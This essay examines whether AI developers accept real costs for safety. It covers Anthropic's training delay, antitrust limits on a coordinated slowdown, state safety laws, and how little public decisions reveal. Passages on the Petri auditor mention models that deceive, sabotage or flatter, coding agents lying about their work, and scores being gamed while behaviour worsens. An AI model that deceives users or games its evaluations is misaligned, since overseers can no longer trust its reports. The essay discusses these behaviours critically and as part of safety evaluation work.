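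The clearest example of a developer accepting a setback for safety is a delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026. It put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights against theft and to improve alignment. Chief executive Dario Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If the nearest rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead. Amodei gave safety as the reason for the delay and said that no incident had prompted it.

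*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to alignment, security and related work, after dozens of earlier transfers. The company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants all developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model in this way, so the wait Anthropic is willing to accept alone is about a sixth to a quarter of the one it would accept if its competitors had to wait too.

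### Slowing down by agreement

If all developers delay by six weeks, none of them falls behind the others. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

AI companies might break the law by agreeing to delay the release of better models. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and a joint delay could look like such an agreement. Felstead (2026) raised this problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic had suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

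In September, Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss it. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow development. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including these two. To win, the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies had an agreement, rather than just supporting the same idea in public.

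Critics disagree about whether an antitrust waiver is necessary. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

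Part of the disagreement is about which measures the companies would share. If they exchange methods for detecting dangerous abilities, their customers lose nothing obvious. An agreement to delay is harder to defend under antitrust law because it keeps better models from customers. Delay is also the measure that would hurt a developer most if it acted alone.

### State laws as a common floor

A law can impose the same cost on all developers without any agreement between them. The table summarises three state laws for large developers, based on *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

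| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

If two rivals must pay for the same audit and the state enforces the rule, neither gains an advantage by skipping it. But none of these duties sets how much performance a developer must give up for safety. GovAI notes that the companies' own frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California and New York, and a published framework can contain a competitor clause.

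The penalties are also small. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A fine of that size could make a developer file a report on time, but it is unlikely to make one accept a six-week delay.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes federal legislation that would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators with employee-like access, and would limit how fast companies can use AI to build more capable AI. He wants the law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. A US law would not bind a developer that operates only in China, so he also calls for coordinating with China and keeping export controls. Huamani and Chan list resistance from President Trump among the obstacles to a slowdown, along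 with profit and competition at home and abroad.

### The argument that competition rewards safety

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models gives companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. The main example is Petri, an automated auditor. It uses one model to hold realistic conversations with the model being tested, to try to provoke deception, sabotage, flattery and other misbehaviour, and another to score the results. Developers can then try to improve the score, as they do with any benchmark. Over 2025, measured misalignment fell sharply at Anthropic, and Google and OpenAI also made significant progress, but Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether".

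Amodei describes another way competition could reward safety. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei considers the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and sees this influence as a way to counteract it.

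The stock market's reaction in November gave this view some support. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% at the opening after it announced the delay. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and the announcement followed a weekend of rumours about an AI breakthrough in defeating encryption, so we cannot isolate the effect of the delay from one morning's price. It is also unclear whether investors valued the extra safety or expected the delay to cost little.

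Rinehart's argument is most convincing for safety measures that customers notice. A company that buys a coding agent does not want it to lie about its work, so training the agent to be honest also improves the product. The performance cost δ of such a measure could be negative, in which case competition would encourage it. But protection against theft by a foreign state or against the design of a biological weapon mostly benefits people other than the developer's customers. The competitor clauses of OpenAI and Anthropic concern this kind of risk. Six weeks before Rinehart's article appeared in April, Anthropic had given competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause.

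The scores are weaker evidence than they look. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, called Petri's measure imperfect but useful as something to "hill-climb on", meaning that developers adjust their models to score better on it. Such adjustments can improve a measure while the behaviour gets worse, as Google's accidental penalty for openly discussed shortcuts showed. Claude's actions on real websites came to light in October, after the improvement that Rinehart describes. Rinehart acknowledges that the trend may not continue in much more capable models.

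xAI is only one company, but it is a counterexample to the claim that the market forces every developer to improve. A developer can attract customers with price, speed or fewer refusals instead.

### Why public decisions do not reveal how much the cost mattered

A company that keeps a safety measure reveals only that it expected the benefits to exceed the cost. Suppose a six-week delay costs $1 billion. A company that values the delay at $1.1 billion and one that values it at $100 billion would announce the same decision, but the first would give up the delay if the cost rose by a fifth. Similarly, a company that drops a measure may have valued it at just under its cost or at almost nothing.

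Anthropic may also have had more than one motive for its delay, such as safety and reputation. It announced the delay less than two weeks after its stock market listing. By then, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters and a coalition of critics had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown. An industry-wide slowdown could protect the leader's position, while a delay by Anthropic alone puts that position at risk, so the delay is better evidence that Anthropic was willing to accept a loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

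The reasons companies give are no more reliable as a guide. A company that weakens a promise has an incentive to blame its competitors, because that sounds better than admitting the promise was too expensive. A company that slows down has an incentive not to mention competitors, now that the September lawsuit relies on such remarks. So if companies mention competitors when they explain why they weakened a promise but not when they explain why they slowed down, legal advice may be part of the reason.

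Outsiders also rarely learn which measures a company rejected because of their cost. If a company adopts the three least costly of ten proposals and announces only those, its public record contains only the sacrifices it was willing to make. Better evidence would have to come from inside the company, for example from evaluators with employee-like access who could compare the proposals with the decisions.
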